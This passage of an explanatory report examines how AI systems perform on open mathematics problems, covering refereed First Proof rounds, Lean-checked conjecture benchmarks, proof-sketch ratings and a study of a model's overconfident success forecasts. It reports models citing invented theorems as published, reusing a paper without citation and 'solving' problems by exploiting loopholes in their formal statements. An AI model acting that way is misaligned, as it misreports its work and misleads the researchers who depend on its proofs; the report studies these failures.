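According to the team's experts, none of the five would justify a research paper on its own. In its later paper on Aletheia, the team counts four open questions as solved and rates three of the solutions as having "negligible novelty" and one as having "minor novelty". Feng and colleagues think people had probably found the remaining solutions too, but had not considered them important enough to publish.

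Bloom has criticized using his site to measure AI progress, because many of the problems solved by AI were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. But he and his co-author Tom Adamczewski call the AI solutions to three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, a watershed. They chose the harder problems in their Lean-based benchmark hoping that solutions would be of similar interest.

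The Gemini study is also unusual in reporting how often Aletheia failed. In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that with AI results, "successes are announced and failures are not". Tao also maintains a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes as an observational record of varied activity. Such a record can show what AI systems have achieved, but calculating their precision also requires counting failed attempts.

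### First Proof's ten problems with hidden answers

Nobody knows in advance whether an open problem has a reasonably short solution, and someone may have already published one unnoticed. *First Proof* avoids both difficulties by using problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they haven't published. On 5 February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) shared ten questions from their own research in *First Proof*, and they kept the answers encrypted until the end of 13 February. Each answer had a proof of at most five pages.

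The first round was an informal experiment. Participants ran their own systems, and mathematicians discussed the solutions on a public forum, but the organizers did not grade them. The most detailed verdicts on Aletheia's solutions come from its developer, Google DeepMind. For *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) consulted at least two academic mathematicians on each problem. Some of these mathematicians were partly affiliated with Google. The team emailed its solutions to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline, so Aletheia could not have copied the official answers.

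The team ran two versions of Aletheia, called A and B, which used different Gemini models. Neither returned a solution to problems 1, 3, 4 or 6. The table gives the experts' verdicts on the other six.

| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
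| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia solved all six problems it answered, because at least one version got each problem right. A user would still need to know which version to trust on problems 5, 7 and 8, and Aletheia's approval does not help because it approved both solutions to each. Of the 12 solutions, nine (75%) were correct.

That is much better than the 31.5% on the Erdős problems, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because the team had improved Aletheia since December and every First Proof problem had a short proof. The sample is also very small. Nine successes in 12 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 91%, and these attempts were not independent, because the two versions answered the same six problems.

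Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that deducts three points for a wrong answer when the confidence target is 0.75. Nine right answers and three wrong ones would then score zero, the same as abstaining on everything. At a target of 0.5, they would score six points.

InfoQ (2026) reported that experts had approved six of the ten proposed solutions, but Aletheia had proposed only six solutions and abstained on the other four problems. A system that answers six questions correctly and leaves the other four unanswered is more useful than one that gets those four wrong, because a mathematician has to spend time finding the mistakes. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer answers in exchange for more reliable ones.

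### What Aletheia's abstentions and checks caught

Experts graded only the answers Aletheia submitted, so their verdicts don't show whether it discarded a correct draft on any of the four problems it left unanswered. Aletheia may also have run out of time on some of these problems rather than rejected its drafts, since the team counted a run that reached the time limit as having no solution. Experts could determine how many correct proofs the Verifier rejected by grading the discarded drafts.

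One of the discarded solutions had passed the Verifier. As a final check, the team prompted Gemini 3 Deep Think to review every output as a journal reviewer would and label it correct, fixable or wrong. The model labelled version B's solution to problem 3 wrong, and the team removed that solution. The model labelled two of version A's solutions fixable and rewrote them. Experts accepted the rewritten solution to problem 5 and rejected the one to problem 7. They accepted eight of the ten solutions that the model had labelled correct without changes. These numbers are too small to show whether the "fixable" label was a useful warning.

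Version A's solution to problem 7 relied on the claim that if a symmetry of order two leaves no point of a space fixed, then a number called the Euler characteristic of the space is even. The argument for this claim requires the space to be finite in a suitable sense, but the solution did not establish that it was. The Verifier approved the solution anyway, and the final prompt's rewrite did not remove the error.

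*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* later used the same proof to test its step-by-step checker. It explains that GPT-5.4 struggled to refute the false claim because counterexamples are hard to find on the web. The proof also relied on an unstated convention of the field, which could distract the checker from the real error. For the test, the researchers therefore stated the convention and removed a second argument that depended on the first, which is help a checker would not have when reading proofs as submitted.

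### Expert verdicts that changed

Five of the seven experts considered version B's solution to problem 8 correct (three of the four specialists in the relevant field and two of the three mathematicians from neighbouring fields). The other two considered it incomplete. Feng and colleagues found that all seven essentially agreed about the mathematics. None found an error, but most thought some steps were vague, and they differed over whether a proof with such gaps was "publishable after minor revisions". If a model had given this solution 70% confidence, it would be hard to tell whether the figure reflected uncertainty about the proof or about how complete a proof must be.

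The team had also recorded its own verdicts just before the deadline, which makes it possible to see how reliable quick expert judgments are. It had assessed nine of the 12 solutions by then. It later changed three of these verdicts:

- Three experts had quickly accepted version A's solution to problem 8, but found gaps when they read it more closely.
- The team had marked version A's solution to problem 10 incorrect because of a misunderstanding with one expert.
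- Version B's solution to problem 7 arrived late, and the team had little expertise in the subject. It guessed that the solution was wrong, based on its experience with other solutions of similar complexity, but the solution turned out to be correct.

Five of the six solutions that the team had called correct turned out to be correct, but two of the three that it had called incorrect were also correct. A study that tested a confidence signal against the early verdicts would have mislabelled three of the nine solutions.

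### The second round and its referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter second round. Between 28 May and 1 June 2026, the organizers themselves ran the AI systems on ten new problems that several leading models had failed to solve in earlier tests. They anonymized the solutions with animal names, and 30 expert referees met at Harvard to grade them, with two or three referees per solution.

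Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. If a proof contained an error, a referee was to choose minor over major revisions only if so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction. Correct proofs passed even when they were badly written or lacked citations.

One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were "harnesses", programs that call publicly available models many times, built by university teams. ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) and the UCLA Moonshot Harness mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, and Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

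| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

If the first two grades count as passes, 17 of 39 solutions (44%) passed, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil has only nine solutions because errors in its connection to OpenAI's model prevented it from answering problem 6.

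The organizers describe only one real disagreement over a grade, about whether to reject a solution or ask for major revisions. The practical test for minor revisions may have helped the referees agree, because it gave them a common standard. The experts who read Aletheia's solution to problem 8 did not have one.

A passing grade did not always mean a complete answer. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities $p$ a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for some values, including a family that seems to be new, and disproved it for others, but left the rest undecided. All three referees asked only for minor revisions. The human solution was also incomplete, proving the inequality only for $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. The people who set the problem suspect a full answer would be very hard to find.

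The systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published results. Three of them solved problem 2 by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. ProofCouncil's solution followed parts of that paper line by line and reused its labels, without citing it. But ProofCouncil also solved problem 5, on random differential equations, using a different approach from the human solution and proving a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called that solution essentially flawless.

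### Solutions that admitted a gap

The second round gave systems little reason to abstain, because it required ten written solutions. OpenAI also told ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in its prompt not to return until it had a complete proof. Systems could still label a solution incomplete. The organizers mention five solutions labeled this way, and the referees rejected all of them.

Such an admission can serve as a confidence signal with two values. None of the 17 passing solutions appears to have admitted a gap, compared with five of the 22 failing ones. This gives an AUROC of

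$$\frac{5}{22} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{17}{22} \approx 0.61$$

All five solutions with an admitted gap failed, but such admissions were too rare to help much. Half of the other 34 solutions passed, so discarding the five would have raised the success rate only from 44% to 50%.

Three of these five admissions came from Momus, and some of those may reflect a technical fault rather than a model's judgment of its proof. Momus's developers reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four calls to the model. One sign was that the surrounding software had inserted disclaimers into the text.

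Failed solutions could be very convincing when the model did not admit a gap. On problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof. It correctly identified the key point but settled it by misstating a known result, treating something that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. The organizers note that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error. On problem 4, the same model easily deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper. That theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove, and it does not appear in the paper.

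The referees repeatedly found that solutions explained routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Careful writing was therefore a poor sign that a proof was correct. Citations may be a better sign, and they are often quicker to check than the proof. The organizers' comments mention incorrect or unsupported citations in at least ten of the 22 failing solutions, compared with at least three of the 17 passing ones.

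### Cost as a sign of trouble

Abouzaid and colleagues published what each system spent on each problem, so readers can test whether expensive solutions were more likely to be wrong. ProofCouncil's four cheapest solutions cost between $36 and $86 each, and all of them passed. Its other five cost between $313 and $951 each, and only two passed. Low cost separated passing solutions from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.89 for ProofCouncil and 0.84 for the UCLA harness.

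These AUROCs are much higher than the 0.61 for admitted gaps, but they come from only nine and ten solutions. For each harness, a random ranking would do at least this well about one time in 21. The two results are also not independent, since both harnesses used the same main model on the same problems. Cost did not help identify passing solutions from the other two systems. The AUROC was 0.52 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which cost $8 to $16 on every problem, and 0.22 for Momus, which had only one passing solution.

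A harness can spend more on a problem when its proofs keep failing its own checks, so a high cost may indicate that the system struggled. Similarly, in programming, a program that passes its tests only after many failures is less likely to be correct.

The amount of computation used mostly reflects how hard the problem is, though, and is less useful for deciding whether a particular proof is right. Problem 7 of the first round took Aletheia about ten times as much computation as it had previously used on a problem, partly because its solutions needed more attempts to pass the Verifier. One of the two solutions was wrong, but the other correctly proved a result that a 2023 book had listed as an open problem. Discarding solutions that took a lot of computation would have eliminated both.

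## Open conjectures settled in Lean

Expert refereeing is slow, and some experts had to change their verdicts on Aletheia's proofs after a quick first reading. Two benchmarks from Epoch AI avoid the need for referees by accepting only proofs written in Lean. *OEIS Open*, from August 2026, has 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a volunteer-edited database of number sequences. FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski and Bloom released in September, has 68 conjectures from Bloom's site of Erdős problems.

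### Proving a conjecture or its negation

Both benchmarks give the model each conjecture in Lean, and the model must prove either the conjecture or its negation. Each task is therefore solvable whether the conjecture is true or false, unless the conjecture can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

One conjecture in OEIS Open is that, for every positive whole number $n$, the remainders from dividing $1^2, 2^2, \ldots, n^2$ by $n$ add up to at most $(n^2-1)/2$. For $n = 5$, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, and the limit is 12. A verifier program could test millions of values of $n$ without settling the conjecture, but Claude Fable 5 proved it for every $n$ at a cost of $86.

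The model works in an isolated copy of Lean, where it can test its proof any number of times. Only the text of the proof leaves that copy, so tampering with it doesn't help the model. An independent checker then compiles the text in a clean copy of Lean and verifies that it proves exactly the given statement using only permitted axioms.

OEIS Open used a checker called SafeVerify, which accepted Claude Opus 4.8's proofs for 147 conjectures. Epoch AI repeated the check with another checker, Comparator, which accepted proofs for 144. Comparator rejected the proofs for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted proofs for two others that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. The two checkers agreed on nearly everything else, which is a good reason to trust them.

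A model can run Lean itself, so it usually has the checker's result before submitting a proof, and its own confidence adds little. It would still be useful to know how often models claim a success that the checker then rejects. Epoch AI has published the rejected submissions for OEIS Open, but the paper gives no count of false claims. For FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom report how many attempts ended without an accepted proof, but that count can include attempts in which the model ran out of money without ever claiming to have finished.

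### How the results grew with spending

| Model | Conjectures | Spending limit per conjecture | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | $200 | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | $200 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | $200 | 29% |

The 100 conjectures are a random sample of the 492. Within each run, the share settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. By that rule, raising the limit from $50 to $200 should add about six points, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained seven. If the trend continued, raising the share settled from 44% to 54% would take a limit of about $2,000 per conjecture. Neither giving models 476,000 mathematics papers to search nor using a more elaborate agent program made a difference.

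These percentages apply only to a selected list of open conjectures. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini to choose 500 of 2,649 open conjectures and translate them into Lean (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026). They asked for conjectures that were interesting but not famous, and that looked suitable for automated proof. For 47% of the conjectures in the final list, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence has no links or references, so few mathematicians have probably tried to prove them.

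### AlphaProof Nexus and its ratings of unfinished proofs

Tsoukalas and colleagues had already tried the same 492 conjectures with their system, AlphaProof Nexus, and settled 44 (9%). The full version uses a model's assessments of unfinished proofs to decide what to work on next, so it tests a kind of confidence.

FunSearch could tell that a cap set of 500 vectors was better than one of 480, and build on the better program. Lean offers no such scale, because it accepts complete proofs and treats all others as incomplete. AlphaProof Nexus supplies the missing scale as follows:

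- Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but may leave some steps unproved.
- AlphaProof, a smaller system trained to write Lean proofs, tries to prove or refute the missing steps.
- A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty.
- The system converts the rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and uses them to choose which sketches to develop further.

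On the usual Elo scale, a sketch rated 1,520 should beat one rated 1,480 in about 56% of comparisons. The rating also reflects clarity and novelty, so it is not a probability that the sketch will lead to a proof.

In OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 settled more than three times as many conjectures without any such ratings, at about the same average cost per success, roughly $10. This doesn't show that the ratings are useless, because the systems differed in many other ways. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two and three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they worked in a simpler program without AlphaProof. The counts also aren't directly comparable, because people reviewed the 44 results and found that the statements were faithful and previously unproved, but nobody reviewed the 147 in OEIS Open.

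A second experiment comes closer to testing the ratings. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full system on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems, and it settled nine. They then tried simpler versions of the system on those nine. The most basic version, in which copies of Gemini work separately and get feedback only from Lean, also settled all nine. Compared with this version, the full system cost between a fifth and half as much on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others.

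This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The nine problems were chosen because the full version had solved them, so the comparison leaves out any problem that only a simpler version could solve. The full version also lets the copies of Gemini share their sketches, which might help even if the ratings were useless. A cleaner test would keep the sharing but choose sketches at random.

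The most direct evidence about the ratings comes from a random sample of unsolved problems, for which Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches. Many of these sketches put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Such a sketch can have 19 of its 20 steps proved and be no closer to a proof. The system still produced such sketches when told not to. On several problems, the top sketches relied on unproved lemmas that the system had invented but described as published results.

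First Proof's referees complained of the same habits in proofs written in ordinary prose, where rushed steps and invented theorems can hide the gap. Lean marks every unproved step, yet the rating model rated these sketches above the alternatives. However, every sketch for an unsolved problem is incomplete, so these cases don't show how the ratings performed when a proof could be found. Comparing the ratings of sketches that led to proofs with the ratings of those that didn't would give an AUROC.

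### FrontierMath Erdős and the cost of a solution

Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from 652 open problems on his site. He included only problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Each model made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. A model with a 3% chance of settling each conjecture would settle none about 13% of the time, so the scores alone are weak evidence that Astra is better. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, which are more informative.

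| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra settled problems 74 and 126 every time for less than $300, so its advantage on these two is probably real. Problem 74 concerns graphs in which every finite part can be made two-colourable by deleting very few edges. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if the permitted number of deletions grows slowly enough.

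Problem 1 dates from 1931 and asks about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with $n$ numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, and Astra disproved it. The $405 success came from the main run. During that run, Adamczewski and Bloom metered Astra's spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. They later recalculated the costs and excluded solutions above $300 from the score, including this one. The correction is imperfect because Astra saw a budget display that overstated how much money it had left, and it may have paced its work differently.

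Astra settled none of the other 63 conjectures. It completed between two and five attempts at each of 56 of them, 172 in all. In the main run, the two successes together cost $465, out of about $20,000 for the whole run. Confidence estimates made before the attempts could have avoided almost all of that spending if they had correctly predicted which two conjectures Astra would settle.

### The failures that announcements leave out

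In his 2026 lecture, published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao argues that most public evidence about AI in mathematics did not come from controlled experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom identify four shortcomings in his account:

- **Reporting bias.** Companies and researchers seldom announce their failures.
- **Costs.** They often leave out the number of attempts and the amount of computation.
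- **Human help.** Mathematicians may have steered the model to an unknown degree.
- **Contamination.** Part of the solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

They add a fifth, which is that different models seldom attempt the same problems under the same conditions.

Calculating a success rate requires the number of problems attempted, which a list fixed in advance provides. Reporting only successes can also hide what it took to find them. An announcement of Astra's solutions to five famous problems could have accurately reported that the cheapest successful attempts, one per problem, cost $1,586 in total. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution.

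Researchers can still choose the best of many runs when the list of conjectures is fixed. Adamczewski (2026) reported in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, on a mailing list for contributors to the encyclopedia, that the best single run settled 147 of the 492 conjectures and all the experiments together settled 160.

Using open problems reduces contamination, but the label "open" can be wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a public library of Lean statements that supplied 50 of the 68 Erdős conjectures. The paper also fixes a separate list of 100 statements from the library that were labelled open. Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus initially solved none of them with modest budgets. The library has since reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved. Thirteen have formal proofs, and one follows from another new result. The other three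 had already been settled in the literature when the list was made, so a formal proof of one of them would have been correct but not new.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it receives, even if that statement doesn't express the intended conjecture. Firsching and colleagues call such a statement a misformalization and distinguish three causes: the person or program writing the Lean version may mistranslate a clear statement, the original may leave a convention unstated, or the original may itself be wrong. Contributors to the library have found and fixed 291 misformalizations, most of them mistranslations.

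OEIS Open includes a conjecture by Neil Sloane, the founder of the OEIS, that one OEIS sequence is the same, apart from a shift, as a sequence shown in a figure in a paper. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, which made the conjecture true by definition, and a model proved it for $3.

When Adamczewski shared the results with the encyclopedia's contributors, they found two more unfaithful Lean statements within hours. Antti Karttunen pointed out that the disproof of a conjecture about one sequence depended on a Lean statement that had confused two other sequences. D. S. McNeil found that a model had "disproved" a conjecture about positive integers by using zero, which the Lean version allowed. A separate model, given the encyclopedia's entry, had flagged this in its plain-language summary of the proof, with a warning that the original conjecture might still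 be true. A model used as a validator can therefore catch some unfaithful statements, but nobody has measured how many it misses.

Tsoukalas and colleagues had tried to prevent such errors by requiring their system to prove that each Lean definition gave the right first few terms of its sequence. This check can miss mistakes in the rest of the conjecture.

Adamczewski recommends treating any conjecture settled for less than $5 with scepticism. In First Proof, by contrast, two of the systems were more often right on the problems where they had spent little. A proof that passes Lean is valid whatever it cost, so a very low cost suggests instead that the statement was easier than intended. The threshold is rough, because many simple conjectures have genuine proofs that cost $3 or $4, and the paper lists a disproof for Karttunen's example at $6.

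An audit of 100 other statements from the library, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only the weaker statements could produce a false success, but even a few can matter when genuine successes are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 statements are too easy and a model proves 27 of them. If it also settles 30% of the 970 faithful statements, about 8% of its successes are false. If it settles only 3%, as on FrontierMath Erdős, about 48% are false.

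Lists of harder problems therefore need more careful statements. When the library had several versions of an Erdős problem, Bloom picked the most representative one. He also reviewed all 18 statements that Epoch AI had to formalize itself.

Checking that a Lean statement matches the conjecture is usually much less work than refereeing a proof, and experts can do it after a model has found a proof. Most of the solutions mathematicians graded for Aletheia's Erdős results were fundamentally flawed. AlphaProof Nexus gave its experts a short list of logically sound proofs, so they could concentrate on what had been proved.

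Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can decide whether a solution answers the intended question. AlphaProof Nexus settled a problem by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The team then used numerical experiments to find a possible counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that it worked. Similar doubts arise over two conjectures that a model in the study by Khaitan and colleagues solved only as worded, and over OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

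### Importance and understanding

A conjecture that is faithfully stated in Lean and validly proved may still be of little interest. The paper on OEIS Open calls the mathematical significance of its conjectures uncertain. Bloom's selection is better in this respect, though an important question can still have an unoriginal answer.

Another problem, according to Tao, is that mathematicians may soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain. Bloom's site already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. Tao thinks a proof contributes fully to mathematics only once other mathematicians have absorbed it and built it into their own work, which takes time and which better software cannot do for them.

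Astra's five solutions are at an early stage of this process. Bloom has written informal explanations, and he found the proof for problem 548 surprisingly short and elegant. He considers the proof for problem 571 the most difficult of the five and expects it will take some time to work out how it relates to earlier research. It is also hard to tell how many distinct arguments the six disproofs of problem 74 contain. After a first look, he and Adamczewski think there are three.

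### Correct arguments that Lean never sees

If a correct argument uses a standard theorem that Mathlib lacks, the model has to prove that theorem in Lean first, which can take more work than the new argument itself. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason. Models also get no credit on the benchmarks for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, although mathematicians often consider a conjecture closed after such a result.

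Results on known mathematics suggest how large this effect could be. Firsching and colleagues tested models on the 100 statements from the audit. Half are solved research problems, and the rest are textbook results and supporting facts. GPT-5.6 Luna proved 26.5% without tools and 62% when it could use Lean as it worked. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 68%, but could not prove 28 of the statements, even excluding the four that were impossible to prove as written.

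Failures to formalize correct arguments would distort a test of confidence. Suppose a model finds ten correct arguments, rates each as 90% likely to be correct, and formalizes six. The benchmark records a 60% success rate, so the model looks overconfident even though all ten arguments were correct. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask the model for both the probability that its argument is correct and the probability that it can formalize the argument in Lean.

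## Forecasts of success on 100 open conjectures

The Lean benchmarks show which open conjectures a model can resolve, but they don't include the model's forecasts. Khaitan and colleagues collected both by having OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures, state its probability of resolving each one, and then try to resolve them all. The model resolved far fewer than it predicted, although its forecasts tended to be higher for the conjectures it went on to resolve.

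### How the model chose its problems

The conjectures come from geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study shapes such as soap films and surfaces that shrink over time. Some of the researchers work in this field, so they could judge the solutions themselves.

The researchers asked the model for problems that it was at least 50% confident of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. To keep it from choosing only easy, obscure problems, they asked for 50 lesser-known ones (L1 to L50) and 50 of medium fame (M1 to M50). One of the medium-fame problems is whether a regular pentagonal drum has the lowest tone of all five-sided drums with the same area. The model gave itself an 85% chance of settling this problem but failed to do so.

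The model made its forecasts on 12 August 2026, and copies of it worked on the problems until 1 September. They could search the web, run calculations, save files and review one another's work. A solution counted only after a separate copy had checked it, and every accepted solution was later written in Lean.

### From 100 problems to 87

| What happened to the problem | Number | Treatment in the main analysis |
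|---|---|---|
| The model solved it while preparing the list | 2 | Left out |
| Published work had already solved it | 6 | Left out |
| The problem statement was unsuitable | 5 | Left out |
| The model solved it after the forecast | 9 | Success |
| Other researchers solved it after the forecast | 3 | Failure |
| It stayed open | 75 | Failure |

The model's list wrongly described five of the six published results as open problems. Three of the five unsuitable statements were not clear true-or-false questions. The model answered the other two, L2 and L30, but only by exploiting conditions missing from the researchers' wording.

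L2 concerns a function $f$ of two variables that satisfies the equation

$$\sum_{i,j} f^{ij} w_{ij} = 0, \qquad w = (\det D^2 f)^a$$

Here $D^2 f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, $f^{ij}$ are the entries of its inverse, and $w_{ij}$ are the second derivatives of $w$. The claim is that if $a$ lies outside the interval from −2/3 to −1/3, and $f$ meets a further geometric condition, then $f$ must be a quadratic polynomial. The model chose $a = 0$. Any positive number to the power zero is 1, so $w$ is constant, its derivatives vanish, and the equation holds for every suitable $f$. The model could then offer a function that is not quadratic:

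$$f(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + y^2) + x^4$$

*A Sharp Bernstein Theorem for Affine Maximal Type Surfaces* (2026), a later paper on the same equation, states the claim for the same range of $a$. A specialist would presumably take $a = 0$ to be excluded, since the equation then imposes no condition.

L30 concerns whether a certain kind of generalized surface must lie inside a smooth one if the two touch closely enough at a point. The model stacked flat sheets above a plane at heights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with rapidly shrinking weights that start at about 0.018 and 0.0000001. The sheets come arbitrarily close to the plane but never lie in it. The original conjecture rules out this construction by allowing only whole-number weights, but the researchers' version omitted that condition.

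### What the Lean files prove

The Lean files total about 13,000 lines and cover 13 problems: the nine successes, L2, L30, and two conjectures settled before the forecasts. Lean accepted every file. The proofs have no unproved steps and use only the three standard axioms.

All nine files for the successes take some of the geometry that Mathlib lacks as given, in assumptions or definitions. The file for L6 and L7, which concern magnetic fields on curved spaces, derives its results from an assumed compactness lemma, a statement that certain sequences of functions have a limit. An expert has to confirm that such facts are true and apply to the problem. Khaitan and colleagues call four of their files essentially unconditional, but these are for L2, L5, L30 and L50, none of which counts as a success.

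To test whether the Lean statements matched the originals, one model translated each statement back into English and another compared the translation with the source. This caught two mistakes in earlier drafts, one of them a missing part of the conclusion for L30. The check compares translations only with the questions as written, so it can't detect when a written question is the wrong one. This is presumably why L2 and L30 passed, along with the other 11 final versions.

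### A nine-dimensional cube

One of the model's counterexamples is short enough to check with a calculator. It refutes L5, a conjecture that Angenent, Daskalopoulos and Sesum (2023), in *Dynamics of Convex Mean Curvature Flow*, made about convex bodies, which are solid shapes without dents or holes. For a convex body $C$ in $d$ dimensions, they define a weighted area of its boundary:

$$\mathcal{H}(C) = (4\pi)^{-(d-1)/2} \int_{\partial C} e^{-|x|^2/4}\, dA$$

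Parts of the boundary far from the origin contribute very little, and the constant in front makes the value of a flat plane through the origin exactly 1. Angenent and colleagues conjectured that $\mathcal{H}(C)$ is always less than 2. This is a natural guess because a very thin slab around the origin has two flat sides, each contributing almost 1.

The model tried a cube that extends from $-a$ to $a$ in every direction. It has $2d$ faces. On each face, one coordinate is fixed at $a$ or $-a$, which contributes a factor of $e^{-a^2/4}$. Each of the other $d-1$ coordinates runs from $-a$ to $a$ and contributes

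$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi}}\int_{-a}^{a} e^{-t^2/4}\, dt = \text{erf}(a/2)$$

where erf is the error function used in statistics. Multiplying these factors and adding up the faces gives

$$\mathcal{H} = 2d\, e^{-a^2/4}\, \text{erf}(a/2)^{d-1}$$

With $d = 9$ and $a = 2.4$, this is

$$18 \times e^{-1.44} \times \text{erf}(1.2)^8 \approx 18 \times 0.2369 \times 0.4716 \approx 2.011$$

Each face contributes only about 0.11, but there are 18 faces. By the same formula, the total for a cube centred on the origin is at most about 1.74 in three dimensions and first exceeds 2 in nine dimensions. Testing low-dimensional cubes would therefore not suggest that the conjecture is false.

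The model found this counterexample while preparing the list, so L5 is not part of the test of its forecasts.

### Forecasts far above the success rate

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |
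| All | 87 | 0.617 | 9 | 10.3% |

The forecasts add up to about 54 expected successes, six times the actual number. Even allowing for chance, the success rate for problems like these is probably between 5.5% and 18.5%. The model was overconfident in every confidence band, so the calibration error, 0.513, equals the difference between the average forecast and the overall success rate.

The table below compares the Brier score with the scores of very simple forecasts. The first two rows come from Khaitan and colleagues, and the rest follow from their results.

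| Forecasts for the 87 problems | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.351 |
| 0.5 for every problem | 0.25 |
| 0 for every problem | 0.103 |
| The overall success rate (0.103) for every problem | 0.093 |
| The success rate of the problem's band | 0.083 |

Forecasting 0.5 every time, which requires no knowledge of geometric analysis, would have scored better than the model. The last two rows use success rates that nobody knew in advance, so they show only what corrected forecasts could have achieved. Replacing all the forecasts with one realistic number lowers the score from 0.351 to 0.093. Correcting each band separately lowers it only slightly more, to 0.083, so nearly all of the correctable error came from forecasts that were too high overall.

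Some of this overconfidence may come from how the problems were chosen. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 open problems. Its estimates average 10% but vary at random, and 100 of them are above 50%. If researchers test only those 100, the model will look far too confident. Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem because its organizers kept questions that models had got wrong.

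The request for 100 problems may also have raised the forecasts. Almost half are between 0.50 and 0.59, just above the minimum, and the model could have filled out the list by assigning 0.50 to problems it would otherwise have rated lower. With a success rate of about 10%, forecasts above the minimum had to produce a calibration error of at least about 0.40. This doesn't excuse the model, which was free to choose any problems in the field, but its calibration error of 0.513 shouldn't be taken as typical of forecasts on problems that someone else has picked.

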